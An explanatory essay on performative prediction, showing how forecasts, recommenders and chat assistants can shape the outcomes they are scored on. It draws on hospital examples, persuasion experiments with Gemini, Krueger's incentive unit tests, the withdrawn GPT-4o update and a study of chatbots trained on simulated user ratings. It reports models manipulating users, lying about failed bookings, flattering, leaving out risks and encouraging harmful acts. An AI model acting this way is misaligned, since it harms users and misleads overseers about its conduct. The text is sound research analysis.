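*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two uses of prediction in hospitals. Some hospitals predict which patients are likely to return soon after discharge, and prevent some of those returns with extra care. Doctors may use a model that predicts death to decide when treatment is futile. If they withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk is high, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will look right. Accuracy measured after deployment would therefore fall when the first model helps patients and rise when the second harms them.

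Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, credit van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) with the point that even a correct medical forecast can be harmful if it leads to a bad action. Radiotherapy for cancer is a good illustration, because a patient with a poor prognosis may still have a lot to gain from treatment. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, with these invented chances of surviving for a year:

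| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| With radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Without radiotherapy | 55% | 10% |

The hospital has always treated everyone, so a model trained on its records forecasts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. The doctors then decide to spare patients the burden of radiotherapy if their forecast is below 50%. They withhold it from the second group, whose fast-growing tumours meant they would have gained 30 points from it, and continue to treat the first group, who gain only five. Overall survival falls from 50% to 35%.

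The model's expected Brier loss over all patients falls from 0.24 before the change to 0.21 afterwards. Its forecast for fast-growing tumours is now 30 points too high, but deaths in that group have become predictable enough to lower the average loss. The model also appears better at telling patients apart. The chance that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 60% to 77%.

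If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the forecasts become 60% and 10%. Both are accurate, and the expected loss falls to 0.165. The doctors keep withholding radiotherapy, so the forecasts also match the next set of records.

A more skilful forecaster would not have helped, because under the doctors' rule 10% is the only accurate forecast for a patient with a fast-growing tumour. A forecast of 50% would get the patient treated, but its expected loss would be 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the 10% forecast. The mistake is to choose who gets treatment by their forecast survival rather than by how much the treatment would help them. To estimate that benefit, the doctors need two forecasts of survival for each patient, one with radiotherapy and one without.

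New records would not reveal the mistake, because the hospital no longer treats anyone with a fast-growing tumour. To find it, the hospital would need records from before it used the model, or from patients whose doctors had ignored the forecast. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same problem in lending, where a bank learns only about the loans it approved.

Nobody in this example chose the model for its effect on patients, but that effect still improved the model's score. A similar improvement in a real hospital would be evidence that the system influenced outcomes, but not that it was optimizing for that influence. The example also doesn't show how often this happens, which depends on how closely doctors follow the forecasts and how much the withheld treatment would have helped.

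### Conversations that change beliefs and choices

As well as publishing a number or ordering a list, a chat assistant can argue with the person whose behaviour it is predicting. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested how far Google's Gemini 3 Pro could change people's views and choices, using nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each experiment was about public policy, investment or health supplements.

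Participants first stated a view or preference on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read cards with one-sided information. Another third talked with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side but not to deceive or invent misinformation. For the remaining third, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. Afterwards the participants stated their view again and could act on it, partly with money from their bonus payment.

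The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. The rows on reversed views include only people who initially disagreed with the side that the cards or the model argued for.

| Result | Cards | Model given a side to argue | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed their choice of investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Reversed their view of a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
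| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated bonus money to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Reversed their choice of supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The effect was largest for investments, where the odds of someone reversing their choice were 3.05 times as high after talking with the model given only a side to argue as after reading the cards (95% confidence interval 2.33 to 3.98). For health, that version of the model did no better than the cards. The differences in donations and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance.

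Conversations changed what people said more than what they did with their money. In the investment experiments, the model given only a side to argue raised the share of reversed choices by 27 percentage points and the share of people who invested their bonus by 8. If this pattern holds elsewhere, it would be easier for a system to influence a score based on stated views than one based on spending. The participants answered right after the conversation, so the results do not show whether an assistant could still affect a survey two months later.

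In most of the experiments, telling the model to manipulate people made little difference to how much it influenced them. In the policy conversations, another language model classified 30.3% of its replies as containing at least one manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% when it was told only which side to argue. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and blaming an outside group with more. These are correlations, and the judging model agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. Even so, a developer who looked only for manipulative language would probably miss much of a model's influence.

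Akbulut and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar findings. In experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, and that personalising the arguments made little difference. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems could persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland with relevant facts and evidence.

The figures may not apply directly to other assistants. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to biased reading, and the cards about supplements were unusually persuasive. Results varied by country, with India differing significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, and people may resist more when choosing how to invest their savings. They may resist less when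 they have trusted an assistant for years.

### Large influence, small gain

A model may strongly influence people without making its forecasts more accurate. Suppose a developer uses the Brier loss to score an assistant on forecasting whether a user will switch investments. At the 35% rate for people who read the cards, an accurate forecast has an expected loss of about 0.23. If the assistant persuades people to switch, the rate rises to 62%, but the expected loss stays about the same because 62% is nearly as far from 50% as 35% is. In contrast, demoting a search result changed the click rate by 19 percentage points and lowered the loss by a quarter.

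The assistant would probably do better by encouraging users to keep the investment they already preferred. In the experiments, 42% of people who initially agreed with the model or were neutral moved much further towards its side, compared with 17% of those who read the cards.

If the developer instead gave the assistant one point whenever a user took its advice, persuading people to switch would raise its expected score from 0.35 to 0.62. The same influence can therefore greatly increase a score for success without improving a score for accuracy. Estimating how persuasive a system is isn't enough to determine how strong its incentive to steer people would be.

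None of these experiments measured the slope $\alpha$ from the theory of scoring rules. The crowdfunding website could measure it by showing different visitors different forecasts for the same campaign. If visitors who saw 80% were four percentage points more likely to back the campaign than those who saw 60%, the slope for an individual visitor's decision would be 0.2. The slope for the campaign's success could be quite different, because success depends on the total amount raised.

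A forecast that affects only a small share of voters can change who wins a close election. Suppose a candidate would win by 510,000 votes to 490,000, but a confident public forecast of her victory persuades 4% of her supporters that they needn't vote. She loses 20,400 votes and is defeated by 400. If she would otherwise have won by 550,000 to 450,000, the same drop in turnout would still leave her well ahead. Researchers can randomise which forecast each voter sees and measure who votes. To estimate whether the forecast changes who wins, they also need to know how many voters see it, whether those voters influence others, and how close the race is.

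The problem also arises when measuring performative power. Hardt and colleagues point out that adding up effects on individuals requires assuming that what one person sees does not affect another's behaviour. This assumption is plausible for two people searching for different things, but much less plausible for depositors deciding whether to join a bank run.

### Who used the influence, and for what

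The clearest evidence that an organisation used algorithmic influence for its own benefit comes from the Google Shopping case, which motivated the search experiment. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. According to the Commission, an update to the search algorithm moved rival services down the results, often by several places, and placed prominent boxes for Google's service on the page. Google challenged the decision, arguing partly that the Commission's data analysis was flawed, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2024.

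Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested a mild version of both changes on searches where Google normally shows a shopping box. They compared a page without the box with one that had the box and listed the first result one place lower. The combination reduced that result's clicks by 53%, or by 66% when they included the effect of advertisements. In the actual case, rivals often fell more than one place, so the experiment suggests that the update could have diverted a large share of their visitors.

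This case shows more than influence, because the company gained traffic from changes to its own algorithm. But the traffic was a commercial benefit, and the case does not show that a learning system found the strategy by trying to improve its score. The manipulation study does not show this either, because the researchers gave the model its goal in the instructions. The model's success shows that it can influence people when asked. It would need this ability to exploit an outcome-based score, but the result is not evidence that it would do so unasked.

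To test whether being scored on an outcome causes a system to steer it, experimenters would need to train otherwise identical systems with and without a reward that depends on the outcome. If only the systems trained with that reward learned to steer the outcome, the reward would be the likely cause.

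## When training turns the incentive into behaviour

Krueger and colleagues ran a closely related test in 2020. They kept the score the same and found that changing only the learning algorithm could turn a system that didn't use its influence into one that did.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show that behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

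Suppose a news site scores a recommender on how well it predicts clicks. If some readers are harder to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive them away. This incentive is hidden from a learning algorithm that adjusts the recommender after each click and ignores who comes back the next day. If the site also runs several recommenders and keeps whichever was most accurate over a month, that could reveal the incentive, because a recommender that had lost its unpredictable readers would have a better record. The recommender still might not act on the incentive, because learning which articles drive people away may be too difficult, or changing readers' interests may improve accuracy more.

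Developers often hide incentives on purpose. For example, a classifier could get a perfect mark by memorising the test questions, so developers keep those questions out of its training data.

When a system doesn't steer outcomes, it is hard to know whether the incentive was hidden from it or it had too little data. Krueger and colleagues addressed this by building environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these "unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code, and present them as the first published method for identifying which learning algorithms reveal such incentives.

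### The unit tests

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance on the next step, so predicting zero for it gives no loss. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total loss of 2 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second reduces this to about 1.25. The learner passes if it keeps predicting zero for both despite the higher loss.

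Ordinary gradient descent passes the test. It moves each prediction towards the number that just came up, which on average pulls the first prediction back to zero. The smaller loss on the next step doesn't affect this adjustment.

Population-based training adds a layer of selection. It trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose first prediction happens to be above 0.5 has a lower loss, so the procedure tends to copy it. Although the loss function is unchanged and each learner still uses gradient descent between selections, large populations trained this way often failed the test.

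The other unit test is for reinforcement learning. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by half a point in the present round and lowers it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its present reward. They counted defection as a pass, even though cooperation earns more overall, because cooperation here stands for any act that sacrifices some score now to change the conditions under which the agent is scored later. Training on present reward alone is supposed to leave no incentive for such acts.

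Agents almost always defected without selection but often cooperated with population-based training, especially in large populations (the team tried 10, 100 and 1,000) and with short intervals between selections. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually successful cooperator for the procedure to copy.

Selection seems to reveal the incentive partly because it evaluates agents over several rounds. When the researchers replaced population-based training with a method that maximised total reward over an interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round.

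But population-based training produced cooperation even when it scored each agent on a single round. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it benefits from its own earlier move. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 0.5, so the procedure replaces one of the others with a copy of it. Two rounds after the switch, both defectors have also defected in the previous round, so they earn −0.5. The cooperators still earn 0, and copies of them soon replace the defectors.

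This correlation can also affect a learner without any selection. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If an agent tends to repeat its last move, its estimate for cooperation comes mostly from rounds worth 0 and its estimate for defection mostly from rounds worth −0.5. Defection can then look no better than cooperation, although it would earn more in any given round. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection and made its first round follow a cooperative move. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect. The failure is possible, but these runs are poor evidence that it would be common.

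### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a fix called context swapping, in which several agents rotate through an equal number of copies of the environment, moving on after every step. An agent that cooperates still gives up half a point, but the benefit now goes to the competing agent that occupies that copy next, so selection no longer favours cooperation.

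In both unit tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen without selection, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrived, the recommender put one article at the top of the page, and the reader clicked on an article according to their interests. Seeing an article at the top made that type of reader more interested in its topic, and more or less likely to return depending on how interested they already were. The recommender could therefore change both its readers' interests (concept shift) and the mix of readers who visited (covariate shift), which are two forms of auto-induced distributional shift.

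The team ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and compared training with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the readership changed faster, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

The simulation was designed so that any recommender would cause some shift, so the relevant evidence is the difference between the two training methods. That difference may arise because better recommenders show people more of what they like and so change them more, even if training didn't favour the change. Comparing recommenders of equal accuracy helps test this explanation. Above 60% accuracy, the ones trained with selection caused more shift than the others, while at low accuracy they caused less. This makes it more likely that selection favoured the shift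 itself, but it doesn't settle the question, because a recommender's accuracy in this simulation depends partly on how much it has already changed its readers.

Adding context swapping to selection had little effect on the shift. Without selection, it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuited to this environment because the copies of the service start with the same readers and then diverge, so the best behaviour in one copy may not be the best in the next. Real groups of users would diverge too, which is a reason to doubt that context swapping would work for a real recommender.

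In each of these experiments, the learners that exploited their influence were scored by the same performance measure as those that didn't. An auditor who examined only the loss function therefore could not tell whether training had encouraged a system to steer outcomes.

### What the gradient leaves out

The Brier loss makes it easy to see why ordinary gradient descent tends to pass. If publishing $p$ makes the true probability $f(p)$, the expected loss is $p^2 - 2p f(p) + f(p)$, and its slope is

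$$2\,(p - f(p)) \;+\; f'(p)\,(1 - 2p).$$

The accuracy term, $2(p - f(p))$, is the effect of changing the forecast while the true probability stays fixed. The rest, the influence term, is the effect of moving the true probability. For the crowdfunding website with an influence of 0.2, the accuracy term is zero at the honest forecast of 70% and the influence term is −0.08, so a slightly higher forecast would lower the loss. The two terms cancel at the best-scoring forecast, 76.7%, where they are about 0.107 and −0.107.

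Suppose the website trains its model on live campaigns. It publishes a forecast $p$, the campaign succeeds or fails, and the training software calculates the slope of $(p-y)^2$, treating the result $y$ as fixed. That slope is $2(p-y)$. On average it equals $2(p-f(p))$, which is the accuracy term alone and leaves out the forecast's effect on the result.

Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that this kind of training leads to fixed points under suitable conditions, even though every outcome comes from the real world. So whether training on live outcomes rewards influence depends on how the procedure uses those outcomes.

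In his 2019 essay *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski lists three names for optimisation that works through one channel and ignores another: "myopia", "stop-gradients" and "directionality". "Stop-gradient" is the most literal, because programmers can make the software treat a quantity as a constant when it calculates gradients.

Hudson's simulation of a principal choosing among eight options is a later and more direct test. Its training deliberately included the influence term, which Hudson calls the simplest way to produce the problem in a toy environment. Forecast errors then reinforced themselves. The less accurate the forecast for an option, the more training pushed the model to keep that option from being chosen, and training also held back corrections that would have made it more likely to be chosen.

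The manipulation declined when Hudson removed the influence term but kept the task and scoring rule the same, which is fairly strong evidence that this term was sustaining it. Pretraining the model on historical data or replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier loss changed the results little.

### Other procedures that tend towards fixed points

Repeated retraining also leaves out the influence term, which is why it settles on a stable model if it settles at all.

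No-regret learning tends towards fixed points because regret builds up when forecasts don't match the probabilities they bring about. A forecaster's regret is the gap between its own total loss and that of the best alternative forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues calculate the alternatives' loss on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's actual reports. Suppose the website has an influence of 0.4 and always publishes 100%, so that 82% of campaigns succeed. Its expected loss is 0.18 per campaign, while a forecast of 82% would have had a loss of about 0.148 on the same campaigns. The website's regret therefore grows by about 0.032 per campaign while it keeps publishing 100%. Under some technical conditions, average regret goes to zero exactly when average error does, although the forecasts may keep moving between fixed points.

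Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their definition of regret with one by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022), which reverses this result. It compares the forecaster's loss with the loss it would have had if it had published a different forecast. Publishing 70% would have given the website a loss of 0.21, so on this definition it has no regret for publishing 100%. Learning algorithms that minimise this kind of regret find the best-scoring forecast.

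### Procedures that reward influence

In policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, the system tries various forecasts, and training makes those followed by good scores more likely. These methods do not calculate how the loss depends on the forecast for a given outcome. With an influence of 0.4, the website's average loss is 0.18 after forecasts of 100% and 0.21 after forecasts of 70%, so training favours 100%, even if the system has no model of why that forecast scores better. A system that stores the average score for each possible forecast and picks the best, as in Q-learning, would also choose 100%.

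How soon it gets there depends on the strength of the influence, because weak influence changes the loss only slightly, while chance makes it vary a great deal from one campaign to the next. The website would need results from about 800 campaigns with each forecast for the difference in average loss between forecasting 70% and 100% to equal two standard errors. With an influence of 0.2, the best exaggeration lowers the loss by less than 0.003, and the website would need more than 50,000 campaigns with each forecast. Weak influence could therefore go unexploited for a long time, even if training rewards exploiting it.

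Selecting models by their performance after deployment also rewards influence, and can do so even if every candidate is honest. Imagine that many towns each have a newspaper and a bank like the one in the bank-run example, but with the highest fixed point at 91% instead of 90%. Ordinary retraining takes some of the newspapers' forecasters to 10% and others to 91%, depending on their first guesses. All their forecasts are accurate, but the forecasters at 91% have an expected loss of about 0.082, compared with 0.090 for those at 10%. A company that kept the best-scoring forecasters and copied them to the other towns would therefore spread bank runs.

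Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar warning about automated searches for a good learning algorithm. A search that compares algorithms by their total score over a period of use will favour those that take their own influence on outcomes into account.

A system might also search over possible outputs each time someone uses it. If it can predict how people would react to each forecast and publishes the one with the best expected score, it will steer outcomes even if its forecasts never affected outcomes during training.

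For the website with an influence of 0.4, the procedures lead to these forecasts if learning succeeds:

| Procedure | What it goes by | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | Fit to the latest outcomes | 70% |
| Gradient steps on live outcomes | Gap between forecast and outcome | 70% |
| No-regret learning, judged on actual outcomes | Loss of other forecasts on the same outcomes | 70% |
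| Policy gradients or Q-learning | Scores that followed each forecast | 100% |
| Selecting deployed models | Each model's score after release | The highest forecast among the candidates |
| Search over outputs | Predicted score of each possible forecast | 100% |

### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski also wrote a story about the problem, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), in which people at a company argue about a machine that learns to predict almost anything. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true if the machine made them, so it would have to choose between them. A mathematician answers that the machine only adjusts its outputs to be more like past observations, whereas a reinforcement learner would plan for a good score. The mathematician adds that the machine might never reach a self-fulfilling prediction and could cycle between predictions instead. An economist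 compares the machine to a prediction market, whose traders can profit by causing events that others did not expect.

The characters are in effect describing different training procedures. The mathematician's account fits gradient steps on observed outcomes, which can cycle, as the epidemic forecast did when it alternated between 5% and 60%. The intern's worry fits a system that searches over its outputs. The economist's account would require parts of the machine to compete for influence over its predictions, and it is much less clear whether ordinary training produces anything like that.

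Even the mathematician's machine could make the world more predictable. Suppose somebody regularly asks it what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next answers reinforce it. No step in this process selects an answer for its effect. More predictable behaviour therefore does not by itself show that training rewarded influence. To show that, experimenters need a comparison like the one between recommenders trained with and without selection.

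Hudson lists four ways in which a system might come to exploit its influence although nobody set out to train it through the effects of its forecasts:

- The model may search over possible predictions, either because developers designed it to or because it learned to do so in training.
- Some selection pressure other than gradient descent may favour influence. Hudson's examples are population-based training and economic competition.
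- A model trained only on historical data may behave differently once it is deployed and knows that it can affect the outcome.
- Developers may build powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradients.

Economic competition is the easiest of these to overlook, because no developer has to decide on it. If customers keep renewing the forecasting service with the best record, they are selecting deployed models by performance. A company could train its forecaster to ignore its own influence and still lose the market to a competitor whose forecaster happened to make events more predictable.

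### Fixed text and live rewards

Someone could object that these results have little to do with present language models, which learn mostly by predicting existing text. A model's outputs during this training can't change the text it is predicting. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to influence outcomes is absent rather than hidden, which is safer.

That is correct for a single round of training on a fixed collection of text. But companies release one model after another, and people's use of each model can shape the data for the next. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned language models on data that users had curated from the previous models' deployment. Later models planned substantially better and found much longer plans than the first ones had. They argue mathematically that this cycle amounts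 to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward.

The experiments used planning problems, so they don't show that such a cycle teaches a model to influence people. Whether it does would depend on what users keep. If they mostly saved and shared forecasts that had come true, self-fulfilling forecasts would be over-represented in the next model's training data. Each round of training would still consist only of predicting fixed text.

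Developers have also added a lot of explicit reinforcement learning. Tillman (2026), in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, thinks that training long chains of reasoning with verifiable rewards has probably sped up progress in general AI capabilities. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. A model can't change the correct answer by persuading anybody, so this training doesn't reward it for influencing people, although it may be able to tamper with a badly protected check.

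The spread of reinforcement learning weakens the objection but does not refute it. Developers now widely use a type of training that would respond to influence if the reward depended on it. A developer could keep the same algorithm and replace the answer key with a record of whether users followed the model's advice, or with their later reports of how they were doing, as in experiments with simulated users. For any particular product, the important question is therefore where its reward comes from. One can infer little about this from the company's use of reinforcement learning or from the share of training that consists of fixed text.

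Finally, a model could learn only from historical data and still steer outcomes after deployment, as in Hudson's third case. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes two problems that would both occur in this case. In goal misgeneralization, a system behaves as intended on its training data but pursues a different goal when conditions change. In auto-induced distributional shift, the system itself causes the conditions to change.

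One forecasting model might report what the evidence supports, while another reports whatever it expects to score best. They give identical answers to questions about the past, because no forecast can change what has already happened and a proper scoring rule then rewards honesty. Their scores on those questions are therefore the same, so training cannot use them to favour either model. Such training may still be more likely to produce the honest model, since historical data give a model no practice in exploiting its own influence. But that is a guess about how learning generalises, and a developer could not confirm it by testing the model on more historical questions.

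## User ratings and wellbeing surveys as reward

A chat assistant can influence the results of a survey of how its users are doing, whereas no system can change the answers to questions about the past. The people who answer the survey have spent weeks talking to the assistant. If a company uses their answers as the reward, the assistant can raise its score by changing their lives, how they see their lives, or which of them answer.

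### Why the average answer might rise

Suppose the survey asks users to rate how life is going from 1 to 10, and the average goes up after an update to the assistant. At least five things could have happened:

- Users are better off, perhaps because the advice about sleep worked.
- They expect less. Someone who used to want eight hours of sleep may now count six as a good night.
- The survey reached them at a good moment, such as just after a cheerful conversation.
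- They have adopted the assistant's view of their lives. If it has spent weeks telling a user that falling out with his friends is a sign of growth, he may report that he is growing.
- The unhappiest users have stopped answering.

The company hoped to improve users' lives. Lower expectations aren't always bad, since a therapist may help a perfectionist expect less, but a user who has given up could give the same answer.

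Losing unhappy users can raise the average rating more than helping them does. Say 80 users rate their lives at 7 and 20 rate theirs at 3, for an average of 6.2. If an update drives away 15 of the 20, the average among the remaining 85 is 6.76, and nobody is better off. An update that helped all 20 unhappy users and raised their ratings from 3 to 5 would bring the average only to 6.6. A company that chose between the two updates by average rating would pick the one that drove people away.

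The company could discover this by following the same people over time, because the 85 who stayed also averaged 6.76 before the update. Following the same people wouldn't reveal the effects of lower expectations, good moments or adopted views, because those change the answers of people who stay. The company could also count every missing answer as zero so that departures lower the score, but this would reward the assistant for holding on to people who no longer need it.

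### Survey answers on social media

Social media platforms already use surveys to help decide what people see. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) describes surveys about how meaningful people find particular friends, pages and groups, and the company updated its ranking algorithms in response. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) separates surveys about a single item, such as one video, from surveys about a person's overall experience, which can include questions about wellbeing. Several platforms reported that predictions from at least one of their models of single-item survey answers correlated with long-term retention (whether people kept using the platform). The correlation depended on the wording of the question and the definition of retention, and no clear public evidence confirmed it.

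Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives figures for one such system. In randomly chosen sessions on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, Meta asks users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just watched matches their interests. A small model learns to predict whether a user would be satisfied with a video. The ranking system then modestly boosts videos with high predictions and demotes those with low ones. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention.

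The Reels test involved real users, and the gains in engagement and retention suggest that the change did more than improve survey answers. But a video can match a user's interests better because the system has learned those interests or because it has changed them, as the recommenders did in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. The Reels test doesn't show which happened. Overall retention could also rise even if a small group of dissatisfied users left.

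Meta weights the answers to correct for people who don't respond. In the example of 100 users, a company could count each of the five unhappy users who stayed four times, to represent all 20, which would bring the average back from 6.76 to 6.2. This works if the five resemble the 15 who left. Suppose instead that the five stayed because their lives had improved from 3 to 5, while the 15 left because theirs had got worse, from 3 to 2. The weighted average would be 6.6, but the true average for all 100 would be 6.15, below the 6.2 from before the update.

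Surveys also have low response rates. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning methods usually treat satisfaction as a sparse reward, and that some replace it with more frequent stand-ins. Meta's system relies on predicted survey answers for the same reason. A recommender that optimised hard against such predictions could raise its score by exploiting the predictor's mistakes as well as by influencing users. According to MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals*, Pinterest has warned that relying too heavily on signals of this kind, including in-app surveys, could give users a bad experience.

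Users see the Reels question right after the video, so their answers measure approval more than later consequences. The same is true of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat assistants.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

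The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also included changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

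Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the model because of the positive results from users.

The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on all of these for the same reason that it did well in training. (In Liang and colleagues' experiment, customers' early satisfaction also failed to reveal the worse shopping chatbot.)

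This is the clearest case of a developer training on real users' ratings and getting a more sycophantic model. But it is weak evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. It also does not show that the model had learned to treat vulnerable users differently.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when trials with users look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure this. Measuring long-term satisfaction would reveal some bad advice that users had liked at first, but satisfaction could still rise because users expected less or because unhappy users had left.

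### Training a chatbot on simulated users

To isolate the effect of the ratings, researchers need to train a model on them and change nothing else. Doing this with real people would be expensive, and possibly unethical if the model became harmful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to simulate the users.

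The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another copy of Llama rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. The updated model talked to more simulated users, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped improving.

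The conversations came from four kinds of situation, which the paper calls environments:

| Environment | Situation | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants encouragement to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | Encouraged it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claimed success, talked the user out of booking, or carried on as if nothing had happened |
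| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Left out the risks and made the user much more likely to try it |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's politics | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had behaved almost entirely well, except for some replies in action advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for Llama.

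Some of what the models learned carried over to new situations. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained on action advice consistently lied about bookings, which it had not been trained on.

Williams and colleagues also let a model trained on therapy talk write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, which they call motivated reasoning. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, so these passages don't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

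### When the user acts before giving a rating

In therapy talk, the model got a good rating by telling users what they wanted to hear. Action advice is closer to outcome-based feedback because the model could also improve its rating by influencing what the user did next.

A typical user asked whether online bingo was a safe way to relax. After the model replied, a second language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead. The software used that probability to pick the outcome at random, then added the outcome to the conversation. The user sent another message and rated the model's answer to that too. GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings in this environment because Llama's were not realistic enough. A conversation's score was the average of its ratings.

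Users who took the harmful action had a good experience, which could make them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Persuading them therefore increased the model's reward, and it learned to leave out the action's drawbacks.

This incentive depends on how long the company waits before collecting ratings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who have just started smoking rate the assistant 8, while those who decided against it rate it 6. If cautious advice leads 20% of users to start and encouragement leads 70% to start, the average rating is 6.4 after cautious advice and 7.4 after encouragement. If the company waits until the smokers have begun to regret it and rate the assistant 4, the averages fall to 5.6 and 4.6, so the reward favours caution.

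Waiting to collect ratings helps here because the users eventually notice the harm and blame the assistant. If the assistant had meanwhile convinced them that only smoking kept them calm, they might still give it an 8.

Williams and colleagues designed their environment so that harmful actions led to better ratings, which they concede was somewhat unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how common this link is, but it does show that training can teach a model to exploit the link where it exists, despite the model's earlier safety training against harmful actions.

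The longest delay in the main experiments was one more exchange. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond the level seen with one or two steps. They expect longer delays to become a bigger problem as training methods improve. This is plausible because selection over several rounds taught Krueger's agents to sacrifice some immediate reward for more later, but nobody has shown it in these environments.

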